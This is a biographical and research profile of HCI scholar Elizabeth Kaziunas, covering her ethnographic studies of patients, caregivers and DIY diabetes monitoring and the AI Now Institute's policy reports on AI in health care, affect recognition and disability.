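# Elizabeth Kaziunas: Research on Health Data, Care Work and AI in Health Care

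## Elizabeth Kaziunas: training, posts and research method

Elizabeth (Liz) Kaziunas is an assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University Bloomington who studies how people live with illness and the records, sensors and software involved in managing it. She was previously a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. There she led a study of AI in behavioral health, the US term for care of mental illness, addiction and related conditions. Her research is relevant to medical AI because a system that does well on stored records still has to work in an understaffed clinic or for a family with its own way of coping. Much of her work describes such settings in detail.

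In *Realizing AI in Healthcare* (2021), a workshop proposal, Kaziunas, Tariq Osman Andersen and four other researchers called the step from a promising algorithm to everyday care the "last mile" and wrote that few machine-learning systems had completed it. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, had mostly worked on explainability, which is whether an algorithm can give reasons that a person can follow. The organizers wanted fieldwork as well. The workshop announcement, posted by the International Society for Presence Research as ISPR's *Call* (2021), invited patients to contribute alongside engineers and doctors. "Few" was the organizers' judgment, and the announcement gives no count. It also dates from before general-purpose chatbots let patients consult an AI without going through a clinic.

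### Education and posts

Before moving into computing, Kaziunas took a BA in English literature and religious studies at Macalester College and an MA in religion at Yale University. She then worked for Project Pericles, a New York non-profit that promotes civic engagement among a consortium of US colleges and universities, where she designed web pages and ran its growing social media presence. During her doctorate she told the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) that the job had set her thinking about "what it meant to use technology socially". Her humanities training may also have shaped her later work on health data, since literature and religious studies both teach people to ask what a text or a ritual means to those who use it. She herself credited the variety of her experience, and the Pericles job in particular.

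She then took a master's degree at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, probably around 2011, judging by her first publications. An online index of her papers, *Elizabeth Kaziunas*, lists two early ones that are not about health. The 2011 paper, written with Jasy Suet Yan Liew and two others, is about the interface of a "socially-interactive dressing room". The 2012 paper, written with Steve Sawyer and Carsten Østerlund, is about how social scientists use cyberinfrastructure, the shared computing and data facilities of large research projects.

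Kaziunas began to focus on health at the University of Michigan, where Mark Ackerman supervised her doctorate. A student profile from the university's School of Information describes two of her projects. In one, she interviewed people in Flint, Michigan, with diabetes, hypertension or kidney disease about how they kept track of health information. In the other, she and a fellow student, Pei-Yao Hung, designed a prototype mobile app called FIT, in which people with chronic conditions would teach one another by video. Users might share a recipe, show how an insulin pump works, or suggest ways to exercise when it is too cold to go outside. She finished her doctorate in 2018 with a thesis on what she called "lived health", meaning health as people manage it day to day with family, data, devices and local services.

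Kaziunas had joined the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, by the end of 2018, the year she finished at Michigan. The institute's annual reports of December 2018 and December 2019 both list her. Her main job at AI Now was the Algorithmic Care Project. The institute's *Elizabeth Kaziunas* page gives her title as "program lead", but she and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, use "Research Lead".

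Descriptions of the project's scope also vary slightly. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes it as a multi-year study of the social impacts of AI in behavioral health, while AI Now describes it as a study of AI in health care generally. In the research statement on her ProQuest profile, Kaziunas emphasizes the experience of living with health technologies that incorporate AI. She also lists two other projects from those years: joint work with AI Now colleagues on the social effects of AI and who should be accountable for them, and DIY Health, an ethnography of groups that build their own open-source health technology.

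Kaziunas moved to Indiana at some point between mid-2021 and late 2022. *The Future of Care Work*, a workshop proposal by Karusala, Ismail and colleagues for a conference in October 2021, still lists her at AI Now. Conference papers go to press some months before the meeting, so she may have moved as early as that summer. A paper on mental-health datasets that she published with two co-authors in November 2022 lists her at Indiana. According to her staff page, she teaches in HCI/d, the university's program in human-computer interaction and design.

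Most of her papers have several authors, and her co-authors changed as she moved between posts. RankDBLP's *Elizabeth Kaziunas*, a publication list covering 2011 to 2026, has eight items with Ackerman between 2013 and 2019. Tiffany Veinot, whose CV, Veinot (2021), lists professorships in information and public health at Michigan, worked on the Flint study. Silvia Lindtner, who studies people who make their own technology, and Joyce Lee, a pediatric endocrinologist, joined the research on diabetes. Sung Won Choi, a physician who treats children with cancer, co-wrote the studies of bone marrow transplant families, and Michael Klinkman, a family doctor, co-wrote the study of behavioral health in Jackson, Michigan. Her co-authors on the dataset paper were Caitlin Lustig, an HCI researcher, and Varoon Mathur, a technology fellow at AI Now. Mathur had expressed concern in AI Now Institute's *In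 scramble to respond to Covid-19* (2021), an article about hospitals' use of predictive models, that responsibility for hard decisions would shift onto algorithms. Her most frequent co-author since the move to Indiana is Chia-Fang Chung, another HCI researcher. Kaziunas was usually first author as a student, but on several papers since 2022 she is last author, a position often held by the supervising researcher in this field.

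### Fields and terms

Besides HCI, Kaziunas places her work in two neighboring fields. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) studies how groups work together through computer systems. Health informatics is the study and design of systems that collect, store and use health information. The three fields overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis. If a child with diabetes wears a glucose monitor, for example, an HCI researcher might ask whether a parent can understand the screen at three in the morning. A CSCW researcher would look at how the parents, the school nurse and the clinic divide the job of watching the monitor, and a health informatics specialist would look at how the readings get into the medical record, and in what format.

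The monitor is also an example of datafication, the turning of everyday experience into recorded data. The effect of lunch on blood sugar, for instance, appears as a curve on a phone. Designers of such tools tend to promise that more data will give patients more control, and Kaziunas does not deny that it can. Her staff page refers to both the possibilities and the "critical dependencies" that come with health technology. A parent who can check a child's blood sugar from the office benefits from the monitor but also depends on a sensor, a phone network and a manufacturer's willingness to share the readings.

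Taking a sociotechnical view means looking at all of that together, as one system made up of a technology and the people, institutions and habits around it. This is useful because a tool's effects can depend on things its designers do not control. Karusala and colleagues cite early research on nursing by a scholar named Wagner, in which even tools that care workers had designed for themselves became instruments of management. Evaluating the software alone would not have revealed this, because the cause was who ran the hospital.

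*The Future of Care Work* also shows how far CSCW has broadened its idea of care, which began with nurses and medical teams. Karusala and colleagues define care work as "the maintenance of people, environments, and communities", and they include unpaid work in the home, domestic service, teaching and political organizing. Drawing on feminist political economy, they argue that technology for care often reproduces the low value society puts on the work. Their argument is a political position as well as a research program. Kaziunas is one of eighteen authors, so the paper is better evidence of whom she works with than of her own settled view, though it cites her Jackson study in support.

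### How an interpretivist study works

Kaziunas describes herself as an interpretivist researcher. Interpretivist researchers study what events mean to the people involved, usually through interviews, observation and documents. She relies on ethnography, in which the researcher spends long periods with people where they live or work, and combines it with design methods.

A study of this kind usually starts with a place and an open question. Kaziunas told UMSI that her question in Flint was what counts as "health information" for people with chronic illness. The researcher then looks for people with direct experience of the subject, often a few dozen at most, and prefers a varied group to a representative one. The interviews follow a loose guide, so that someone asked about pills can start talking about a broken car or a sister who works at the pharmacy. Between interviews, the researcher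 may sit in on appointments or support groups and collect documents such as diet sheets and discharge forms.

Analysis begins during fieldwork. The researcher labels passages in the transcripts, groups the labels and looks for cases that do not fit. Early findings change the later questions. Fieldwork stops roughly when interviews no longer turn up anything new.

Kaziunas's research explains how something works and often introduces a new concept. Kaziunas, Klinkman and Ackerman (2019), in *Precarious Interventions*, followed people in Jackson through clinics, health policies and local services, and analyzed these together as infrastructure. Kaziunas, Lindtner and colleagues worked with do-it-yourself diabetes groups and developed the concept of "lived data" to think about numbers that people have to live by. Neither study was designed to produce percentages.

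Small studies like these are good at discovering problems but bad at measuring them. Suppose a device fails one user in ten in a particular way. If a researcher interviews twenty users at random, the chance that at least one of them has had the failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The chance is higher if the researcher seeks out people who are likely to have had trouble. One clear case is enough to show that the failure exists and that a design can't assume it never happens, and a long conversation may show how it came about.

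Now suppose that eight of the twenty report the failure. That is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result) runs from about 19 to 64 percent. This calculation assumes random sampling, so an ethnographer who sought out people with trouble to report cannot use it to estimate how common the failure is.

Interviews and fieldwork can't measure the size of an effect, because they have no comparison group. According to UMSI's profile, the FIT app "helps patients overcome barriers" to following their doctors' recommendations, but in the same article Kaziunas calls it a prototype and describes what she and Hung "were imagining" users could do with it. From interviews, the designers could learn which barriers people face, and perhaps that people would prefer a video from a neighbor to a leaflet. Finding out whether the app changes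 what patients do would require a trial in which some people get it and others don't. Similarly, a fieldworker studying AI in a clinic can find out that nurses ignore an alert, and why, but not whether patients fare better overall with the alert.

Interpretivist work is more than a rough draft of a survey, because it can find things that a survey may miss. A survey writer has to decide beforehand what to count. A questionnaire on "health information" that lists the doctor, the leaflet and the website will never pick up the sister at the pharmacy, however many thousands of people fill it in. The Flint question was about this problem. The two kinds of research depend on each other, but someone has to find out what the categories should be before anyone can usefully count.

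Carrying a finding to another place takes some care. An account of Jackson does not automatically hold for a city with other clinics, other bus routes and another mix of insurance. What can travel is the mechanism, and a reader has to check whether the conditions behind it are present in the new place too. That puts a burden on the researcher to describe those conditions in detail, which is partly why papers of this kind run long. (The Jackson paper takes up 27 pages.)

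The method also depends on the researcher's judgment and on the honesty of the people interviewed. Two researchers may group the same transcripts differently. They can compare their labels or ask participants whether they recognize themselves in the findings, but other readings remain possible. A study that recruits strangers online and pays them can attract people who invent a diagnosis for the fee, and two or three such interviews out of twenty could distort the findings. *Forms of Fraudulence in Human-Centered Design* (2024), which Kaziunas wrote with seven others, treats fraud as a problem that qualitative HCI researchers need to tackle together.

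## Field studies of patients, caregivers and families

Between 2013 and 2019, Kaziunas published field studies of people with chronic illness in Flint, parents of children having bone marrow transplants, families who modified their own diabetes devices, and people using behavioral health services in Jackson. In each study she looked at the work that illness creates for people who are not clinicians. Medical records leave out much of this work, so designers who start from those records are likely to overlook it.

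### Chronic illness in Flint

The Flint research first appeared in 2013, in a conference paper with Ackerman and Veinot about how people adapt medical advice to the place where they live. *Designing for Lived Health*, a book chapter (Kaziunas and Ackerman, 2015), explains what the findings meant for software. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with chronically ill residents and also talked to doctors, nurses, diabetes educators, church health workers and members of neighborhood block clubs. The chapter does not say how many people took part. It focuses on the city's north side, a historically African American area that had lost jobs, families and then public services. Residents described unlit street lights and discontinued bus routes.

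Some participants said a consultation could last as little as five minutes, which left no time to ask why the doctor had prescribed a drug. Others hid their lapses from doctors they liked because they were afraid of being "fired" as patients. People with diabetes also got conflicting advice from primary care doctors, who told them to give up all "white foods", and diabetes educators, who taught them that rice and potatoes were safe in moderation.

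People adapted health advice to their circumstances. If the local store had no fresh produce, they rinsed the salt off canned beans and ate frozen fruit. If money ran out, they rationed blood pressure pills and shared diabetes test strips with friends. Some drank vinegar for their blood pressure, as their families had always done. The researchers call this "localizing" health information. The term covers both sensible adaptations, such as rinsing beans to remove salt at no cost, and dangerous ones, such as rationing pills, which can leave blood pressure uncontrolled.

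In some congregations, members would "not claim" their diabetes, because claiming it implied a lack of faith in God's power to heal. People who believed this might refuse medication or avoid a diagnosis. Many churches disputed the practice, and one man said that church leaders would pray with a sick member and the pastor would then offer a ride to the doctor. Some diabetes educators had learned to work with these beliefs. One didn't argue with religious patients about claiming, but told them that high blood sugar "begets" higher blood sugar and talked about how the body "was designed to function".

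Kaziunas and Ackerman compared this with the personal health record, software that lets people keep and share their own medical information. Its promoters expected it to transform health care, but few people used it, so Google closed its version. The chapter traces how "personal" gradually came to mean "patient". A 1998 proposal left room for people's own notes on diet and mood. A 2008 US report described health records connected to insurers, public health officials and research institutions, but it had no separate category for family and friends, who in Flint were often the people who made medical advice usable.

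Kaziunas and Ackerman proposed designing for "lived health" instead. They adapted the idea from "lived religion", Robert Orsi's approach to studying faith through everyday practices, such as street festivals and urban shrines, as well as official theology. Kaziunas's master's degree in religion probably helped. Such a system would show medical advice next to the community's versions of it. In the prototype of FIT, the app for people in Flint with chronic conditions, a user could read the official account of a condition and watch a neighbor explain what a test result or an instruction meant in practice.

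This has a safety problem. A video about rinsing beans and a video about vinegar would look equally trustworthy unless someone checked them, and the chapter does not settle who would. The chapter does treat medical knowledge as valuable, and it acknowledges that designers don't yet know how to build anything as flexible as it calls for.

### Caregivers of children having bone marrow transplants

Parents of transplant patients have to learn a great deal of medicine in a few weeks. Doctors first destroy the child's diseased marrow with high-dose chemotherapy and sometimes radiation. They then infuse healthy stem cells, much like a blood transfusion, and the family usually waits in the hospital for two to four weeks while the new cells grow. During this time the child has very little defense against infection. Later the donor's cells may attack the child's body, and the drugs that prevent this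 also weaken the immune system. A child can be on more than 15 medications at a time.

For *Transition and Reflection in the Use of Health Information* (2015), Kaziunas, Buyuktur and colleagues studied caregivers of children treated at a teaching hospital in the US Midwest. The hospital required a parent or other caregiver to stay with the child essentially around the clock for the first two or three months after discharge. The team interviewed ten caregivers: six mothers, three fathers and a grandmother. Kaziunas observed ward rounds and consultations for about ten hours, and the team read 371 posts on five websites that the families kept. Clinical staff had referred the interviewees, and every child had reached the outpatient clinic. The interviews therefore leave out families whose child died on the ward, and probably some who got on badly with the staff.

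Parents learned by watching the nurses and then doing the same tasks under supervision. At home they cleaned catheters, gave infusions, and wrote down what the child ate and drank. "That line goes right into your child's heart," one mother said of the catheter. A father said it sometimes took 12 hours to get his ten-year-old to take his medicine. The family eventually resorted to a feeding tube.

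The sociologist Anselm Strauss distinguished information work, such as learning a drug schedule, from emotion work, such as keeping one's composure. Kaziunas and colleagues found that parents usually did both at once. The mother who worried about the catheter had read everything she could about infection. She and her husband got rid of their carpets and curtains, and she washed the walls every day. During the interview she said this was probably how they had coped. A designer who considered only the information work might have sent her a fact sheet on how much cleaning is enough, and would have missed why she cleaned so much.

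Another father, whom the paper calls Martin, had seen his son through three transplants. The doctors had told the family not to keep pets because of the risk to the boy's immune system. His parents bought him a German shepherd anyway, at a time when, according to Martin, he had a 6 percent chance of living and could not go to school. Martin understood the rule but was weighing it against his son's wish for a normal life.

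The researchers call this weighing "reflection work", the labor of reconciling clinical information with feelings and values while moving between the hospital and home. They relate it to liminality, the anthropologist Victor Turner's term for the in-between stage of a ritual, when people have left one role but not settled into the next and may question what they used to take for granted. On this view, a parent who seems stubborn to the staff may still be working out how hospital and home fit together.

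That reading is generous, and the staff are sometimes right. When a mother called June wanted to give her daughter mushroom tea to strengthen her immune system, the pharmacist explained that mushrooms could cause a fungal infection. The staff still took her seriously, asking her to bring the package to the clinic and talk to them before using it. The paper similarly argues that design should focus on helping people grow into a very different life and treat conveying facts as secondary. The researchers had not yet built a tool to test this.

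Kaziunas, Hanauer and colleagues (2016) also wrote a more conventional companion paper for medical readers, *Identifying unmet informational needs in the inpatient setting*. They again used observation and interviews, this time with patients as well as caregivers. They divided caregiving into three stages: learning to deal with the health system and talk to the medical team, managing each day, and moving to long-term outpatient care. They recommended giving families real-time access to the electronic record, information about the care team and any clinical trial the child was in, and proper preparation for discharge.

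Most items on that list involve information transfer, which the 2015 paper had called secondary. The two papers are compatible if someone also helps parents interpret what they see. One caregiver in the earlier study mistook LDH, a marker of tissue damage, for a kind of cholesterol. The 2016 paper suggests that meeting families' information needs could reduce anxiety, but a live feed might also increase anxiety for parents who clapped or fell silent over the daily blood count. BMT Roadmap, a later tablet prototype, combined laboratory results and medication data with home-care education and discharge goals. Its developers planned to test first whether it was feasible for families to use during the hospital stay.

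### Do-it-yourself diabetes monitoring

Some families of children with type 1 diabetes had already built their own live feed of the child's blood sugar. In this disease the body stops making insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into the cells, so the family has to supply it by injection or pump. Too much insulin can lower a child's blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. This can happen during sleep, and a small child may not be able to describe the warning signs.

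A continuous glucose monitor has a thin sensor under the skin that measures sugar in the fluid between the cells, typically every five minutes. A transmitter sends each reading by radio to a small receiver. Early products sent the readings no further, so a parent had to be close enough to see the receiver's screen. A father named Costik wrote software to get the readings off the receiver. According to Patient Innovation, a website about inventions by patients and caregivers, he first used a laptop, then an Android phone connected to the receiver by a USB cable. The phone uploaded the readings to the cloud, and from there they reached a parent's iPhone.

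Costik shared his code so that others could build on it. Lane Desborough, whose son also had type 1 diabetes, contacted him, and their collaboration led to Nightscout, free software for watching a child's readings from anywhere with an internet connection. Families began using it to share readings in 2014, without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Device makers released their own approved sharing features in 2014 and 2015.

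With the readings on a phone, a parent at work can see that a child's blood sugar is falling before gym class and call the school. At night, the parent can sleep until an alarm goes off, where before they might have had to get up and check. According to Fab NHS Stuff's page supporting the Nightscout software, carers will know "when to react and when to relax", and Nightscout has more than 20,000 members worldwide, who also provide online support at all hours. This large membership is good evidence that families wanted the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool made their children healthier.

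In *Caring through Data* (2017), Kaziunas, Ackerman, Lindtner and Lee studied the social and emotional side of living with health data. Later scholars have cited the paper when warning that care for a patient's data can turn into "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating every problem as one that technology can fix. In *Lived Data* (2018), Kaziunas, Lindtner and colleagues drew on ethnographic research with do-it-yourself groups that were opening up diabetes devices and data controlled by companies. The title refers to everything that goes into producing a number and living by it, including needles, support groups, legal processes and code.

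Kaziunas and colleagues argue that tools meant to empower patients also create "radical dependencies". Nightscout, for example, gives a parent current readings only when the sensor, the receiver, the uploading phone, the server and the parent's phone are all working. In a hypothetical case where each works 99 percent of the time and fails independently, all five work together only about 95 percent of the time, which leaves the parent without current readings for roughly 70 minutes a day. Families who escape the manufacturer's restrictions also come to depend on volunteers who maintain the software and answer questions at night.

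The *Lived Data* research describes people writing code, making charts and modifying devices in addition to doing medical tasks, and it links this new technical work to a shift in medical expertise. A parent who has studied months of readings may know a child's patterns better than a doctor who sees the family a few times a year. This can improve care, but it also moves responsibility onto the parent.

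The researchers also identify physical and emotional burdens. A parent who used to worry because there was no information may now worry about each new reading. A reading every five minutes makes 288 a day, and any of them might call for a decision about food or insulin. A phone that stays quiet all night could also cause worry, since the child may be fine or a battery may have died.

The readings can also cause arguments. A parent who sees a spike after lunch may text to ask what the child ate, and a teenager may take the question as an accusation. Two parents may disagree about whether to wake the child over a reading at two in the morning. Research on family conflict over monitoring predates Nightscout. A 2012 study by Toscos, Connelly and Rogers, cited in the 2015 transplant paper, described how health-monitoring technology can strain relations between parents and children. But monitoring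 can also bring families together. Cha and colleagues (2024) studied 22 pairs of children and parents and found benefits in tracking health data together. It probably matters a good deal whether the child takes part in the tracking.

A glucose monitor has more users than the person wearing it, and designers could take this into account. A display could show how old the latest reading is, so that nobody assumes a child's glucose is stable when the battery has died. Parents could take turns receiving the alarms, and an older child could have some say over who sees the data. These are only examples, but they address burdens that a designer would miss by asking only whether the readings were accurate. However, people who join a do-it-yourself group already have a monitor, and many have technical skills and spare time. A family without these might find the same system much harder to live with,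 or might never get it running.

### Jackson and the 2018 thesis

In their 2019 study of behavioral health in Jackson, Kaziunas, Klinkman and Ackerman looked beyond families to the services around them. This matters for design because a good tool can fail for reasons its designers never considered. For instance, an app that reminds someone of a therapy appointment helps little if the person cannot get there or the clinic has stopped taking their insurance.

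Kaziunas uses the term "ecologies of care" for the whole network of people, services, tools and resources on which a person's care depends. In her 2018 thesis, where the term also appears, she draws on three field sites to criticize two common kinds of health technology: large "patient-centered" systems, which in practice follow the clinic's procedures, and commercial self-care products such as fitness trackers, which are designed to change one person's behavior.

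Her field studies give reasons to doubt both. Martin could learn from a hospital portal that pets were forbidden, but it could not help him decide what his son's remaining time should be like. A fitness tracker could prompt someone on the north side of Flint to walk more, but the street lights would still be out. In her thesis, Kaziunas asks designers to consider the emotional labor of family and friends, the ties between bodies, data and machines, and the resources and expertise available locally. She offers this as a way of analyzing care, so a hospital would still have to work out what to buy or build.

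### What small samples can tell designers

A hospital that can afford only one new feature might reasonably object that a study of ten caregivers cannot show whether most families need help with medical jargon, drug schedules or loneliness. The objection is stronger for the Flint and diabetes studies, because Flint was under unusual strain and the families in the diabetes study were unusually determined.

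The transplant researchers reported only findings shared by caregivers of different backgrounds, and they compared the interviews with observation and the families' own posts. Their second round of interviews produced the same themes as the first. These checks make it less likely that the main findings came from one or two unusual cases, although all the families had used the same hospital. In their Flint study, Kaziunas and Ackerman say they believe that social context matters in every community and that scarcity only makes it easier to see. That seems plausible, since well-off patients also have relatives and beliefs, but a study of Flint alone cannot establish it.

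Much of what these papers recommend does not depend on knowing what most patients need. If some people keep their health information as a family and others keep it alone, a record that allows both will serve them better than one designed for the larger group. But every extra option takes money to build and makes the software harder to learn, so someone eventually has to count users to decide which options are worth having.

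### Work at Indiana

Since moving to Indiana, Kaziunas has continued to write about the gap between medical advice and everyday life. In *Care Frictions*, Burgess, Kaziunas and Jacobs (2022) critically reframed patient "noncompliance" in the design of health technology. The medical term means not following treatment advice, and it suggests that the patient is at fault. The Flint research shows why designers should be wary of the term. A pharmacy's refill record has the same gap whether a patient forgot her pills, could not pay for them or refused to claim the disease, and a reminder app helps only if she forgot.

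In 2024, Kaziunas published a journal paper with Yuxing Wu, Andrew Miller and Chung. She also has a 2025 paper with Chun-Han Ariel Wang and Chung and a 2026 paper with Cristina Bosco, Ege Otenen and Patrick Shih, both at CHI, the main conference in HCI. Wang and Chung also worked with her to organize the 2024 workshop on fraudulent participants in qualitative research.

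## The AI Now reports and her public statements on AI in health care

At AI Now, Kaziunas also co-wrote policy reports. Each year the institute gathered news stories, court cases and other people's research on AI, and used them to make recommendations to governments and companies. Unlike her field studies, the annual reports present no new experiments or fieldwork.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute and led it at the time. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first university research center to focus on AI's social significance. In 2018 the institute also joined the American Civil Liberties Union and more than 30 other organizations in calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies. The reports are partly advocacy, written by people who were looking for things that had gone wrong. Like small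 field studies, they can show that a harm happens but not how often.

Kaziunas is one of ten named authors on the 2018 AI Now report and one of sixteen on the 2019 report. Neither report credits passages to individuals, so the claims belong to the group.

### Home care and hospital software in 2018

The clearest case of harm in the 2018 report comes from Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, moved there in 2008 and joined a state program that pays for help at home. She spent most of her waking hours in a wheelchair and had stiff hands. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used new software with a proprietary algorithm, which cut her allotment to 32 hours. Dobbs was given no explanation and no chance to object.

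A lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas said hundreds of other disabled people had lost hours. Legal Aid sued and won. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the court found the new system erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then people had gone without care.

Whittaker and colleagues concede that human assessors can be biased too, but they are concerned that a faulty formula harms more people than a harsh nurse would, because it is applied to everyone in the program. The errors are also hard to spot from a single case. Dobbs could see that her own hours had dropped, but it took someone with many clients to see a pattern.

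They propose that companies selling such software to governments waive trade secrecy so that outsiders can examine the software. They also want more funding for legal challenges, and "algorithmic impact assessments", in which the people affected can question a system, and perhaps reject it, before an agency starts using it. The proposal to waive trade secrecy had some support in the courts, since most judges in the lawsuits AI Now reviewed put constitutional and civil rights ahead of the vendor's interest in secrecy.

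These remedies would help someone like Dobbs find out why her hours had fallen, but they might not get the hours back. Whittaker and colleagues write that agencies often bought such systems under pressure to cut costs, and an agency with a smaller budget can cut hours even with a transparent formula.

The hospital cases are less clear. IBM was selling Watson for Oncology, software that recommends cancer treatments, and hospitals in several parts of the world were already testing it when journalists obtained internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. That is good evidence that IBM's marketing overstated what the product could do, but the report identifies no patient who was harmed. It also mentions DeepMind's Streams, an app that supports decisions by nurses and other staff. DeepMind had promised not to share patients' data, and critics feared that the promise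 would lapse when the app moved to Google, which has the same parent company.

Whittaker and colleagues recommend applying truth-in-advertising law to AI products in cases like Watson. They also want to give existing regulators more power over AI in their own fields, because a general AI agency would know too little about medicine or schools. In US medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would do much of this work. But the report relays worries that the FDA moved too fast in clearing an Apple Watch that records heart rhythms and warns of irregular ones. Specialist regulators would be an improvement only if they had the staff and evidence to reject products.

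### Health data in the 2019 report

Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) devote section 2.6 of the *AI Now 2019 Report* to health. They accept that machine learning can accurately detect some skin cancers and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but they found little published research on whether AI improved patients' health or experience of care. Most of the section is about who gets medical data and what happens to it afterwards.

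Their main example is Project Nightingale, a partnership between Google and Ascension, one of the largest non-profit health systems in the US. Google moved Ascension's records to its cloud service and in return could use patient records to develop AI, which it could also sell to other hospitals. A whistleblower reported that the records still identified patients.

Removing names may not be enough to protect patients' privacy. Crawford and colleagues cite one study that matched patients across two sets of records stripped of identifying details, and another that reconstructed faces from MRI scans well enough for facial recognition software to identify them. A hospital could therefore follow HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, and still expose its patients. The report also cites a lawsuit alleging that Google could identify the patients in almost every record it had received from the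 University of Chicago's hospital. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2020.

The last of the report's 12 recommendations is that lawmakers require informed consent for the use of any personal data in health-related AI. Crawford and colleagues compare medical researchers, who have to explain risks and let people withdraw, with engineers who copy training data from whatever public sources they can find. Their section on health mentions attempts to diagnose depression and schizophrenia from social media posts. People who write such posts probably don't expect them to be used to train psychiatric tools.

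Asking patients for consent can make the data less representative, a problem the recommendation does not address. Suppose that a fifth of a hospital's patients have no insurance, and that half of them agree to share their records, compared with 80 percent of insured patients. The uninsured would then make up only about 14 percent of the patients in the data. A system trained on that data might work less well for them, another of the harms the report warns about. It cites medical imaging data that did not account for darker skin, and cancer recommendations that could be worse for some racial groups because the patients in the training data were mostly white.

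Consent also doesn't fix a badly chosen measure. Optum, a US health company, had an algorithm for finding "high-risk" patients who might need extra help. According to the report, it relied on how many medical services a person had used. If two people with diabetes were equally sick, but one saw a doctor every month and the other could not get time off work, the algorithm would rank the second as healthier. It would do so even if both had consented, and adding more patients would repeat the mistake. Crawford and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand the circumstances in which the data were recorded. Kaziunas interviewed people in Flint who rationed pills and hid lapses from their doctors, which suggests how much a medical record can miss.

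The section also covers the effect on medical staff. European and North American radiology societies had warned that AI might steer clinicians toward profit or quality targets without helping patients, and that administrators would start treating radiologists as data. Eric Topol, a physician and AI researcher, argued that AI would restore a human dimension to medicine only if doctors organized to demand it. Crawford and colleagues want patient groups, family caregivers, community health workers and nurses to have a say as well. Their proposal is weaker than it sounds because they don't explain how a nurse or a parent could stop a hospital from buying a bad system.

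### The call to ban affect recognition

Affect recognition is software that infers emotion, personality or mental state, usually from a face. In 2018 the AI Now group asked for strict regulation of it. In 2019 the group asked regulators to ban its use in important decisions and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. The group's examples of such uses were job interviews, insurance pricing, and assessments of students' performance and patients' pain.

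The scientific argument concerns the labels that such software learns from. Many developers rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that everyone has the same few basic emotions and shows them in the same way. They label photographs "angry" or "sad" and train a system to predict the labels. But if people scowl when concentrating, the label "angry" is sometimes wrong, and the system learns the error. It could match the labels 95 percent of the time and still be a poor guide to what people felt. The 2018 report cites Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists, who reject Ekman's fixed categories and stress culture and context.

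Another concern is that automated readings of the face would make political abuse of psychiatric diagnosis easier to carry out on a large scale, and harder to challenge because the results seem objective. The psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl (the report calls him Jamie) documented such abuse in the 1960s, when doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in Black people who supported the civil rights movement.

The ban is hardest to justify for pain detection. A newborn, a sedated patient or someone with advanced dementia may be unable to say that anything hurts. Nurses already check their faces for grimaces, but a tired nurse can miss one at night that a camera might detect. The scientific objection is also weaker here, because detecting a grimace doesn't require a theory of basic emotions. A ban could leave these patients' pain untreated because of a principle that makes more sense for job interviews.

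One reply is that a camera can also miss pain, and staff may stop checking on a patient whose screen shows no sign of it. A hospital might also use the tool on patients who can speak, and believe the software over a woman who says she is in agony. These are good reasons to forbid software from overruling a patient or lowering a dose. They are weaker reasons to forbid an alarm that only calls a nurse to the bedside. The 2019 wording, that affect recognition should play no role in such decisions, would apparently rule out the alarm too. A trial could compare patients' pain with and without the alarm. Neither report discusses this option.

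The law has since moved partway toward AI Now's position. The European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions at work and in education since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Its preamble classes pain as a physical state rather than an emotion, so AI Now's medical example falls outside the ban. Illinois went further on mental health care in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states, though AI may still help with paperwork. Coverage elsewhere in the US is patchy. In *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, AI Now complains that bills on health care AI tend to neglect workers, and that the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed body, failed to develop independent benchmarks.

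### Disability and unwanted diagnoses

Kaziunas also wrote *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) with ten others. The report documents and expands on a workshop that AI Now held in March 2019 with Microsoft and New York University's Center for Disability Studies. The participants included disability scholars, AI developers and HCI researchers.

The report begins with two ways of understanding disability. In the medical model, the problem lies in a person's body or mind and the remedy is treatment, while in the social model it lies in surroundings and attitudes that shut the person out. Under the social model, for example, a wheelchair user facing a flight of stairs needs a ramp rather than a cure. The group also acknowledges critics who say that strict versions of the social model play down bodily difficulties such as chronic pain.

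This matters for AI because a diagnostic system needs some standard of what is normal. Whittaker and her co-authors ask who sets that standard and what happens to people the system marks as outliers. They note that a diagnosis can have profound consequences "whether accurately or not". Someone correctly diagnosed with depression might still lose a job if an employer saw the diagnosis. They therefore ask how people could contest an automated diagnosis, or opt out before the system makes one. Improving accuracy would not answer either question. But opting out is harder to defend when a warning might save a life, and the workshop did not settle when people should be able to do so.

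### What Kaziunas has said in her own name

Parts of AI Now's 2018 and 2019 reports resemble Kaziunas's research, but this does not show that she wrote them, because the ideas are common in her field and other people at AI Now also worked on health. The health section of the 2019 report calls for the expertise of family caregivers and community health workers, whom she had interviewed, and lists HCI among the fields that could help. The 2018 report has a passage on "invisible work", a concept from research on unpaid care, and another on treating AI as infrastructure, much as she and her co-authors analyzed services in Jackson as infrastructure. Mathur (2019), in testimony for a New York City Council hearing on electronic health records, described the Google and Ascension deal in much the same words as the 2019 report. He may have drafted that passage, or both texts may have drawn on shared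 notes.

The workshops on AI in health care that she co-organized in 2019 and 2021 are closer to her own research, but she also wrote the proposals for them with others. Her interview with the University of Michigan was about her early career and chronic illness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's profile adds science and technology studies, which examines how society shapes science and technology, to her list of fields, but does not give her views on AI policy.

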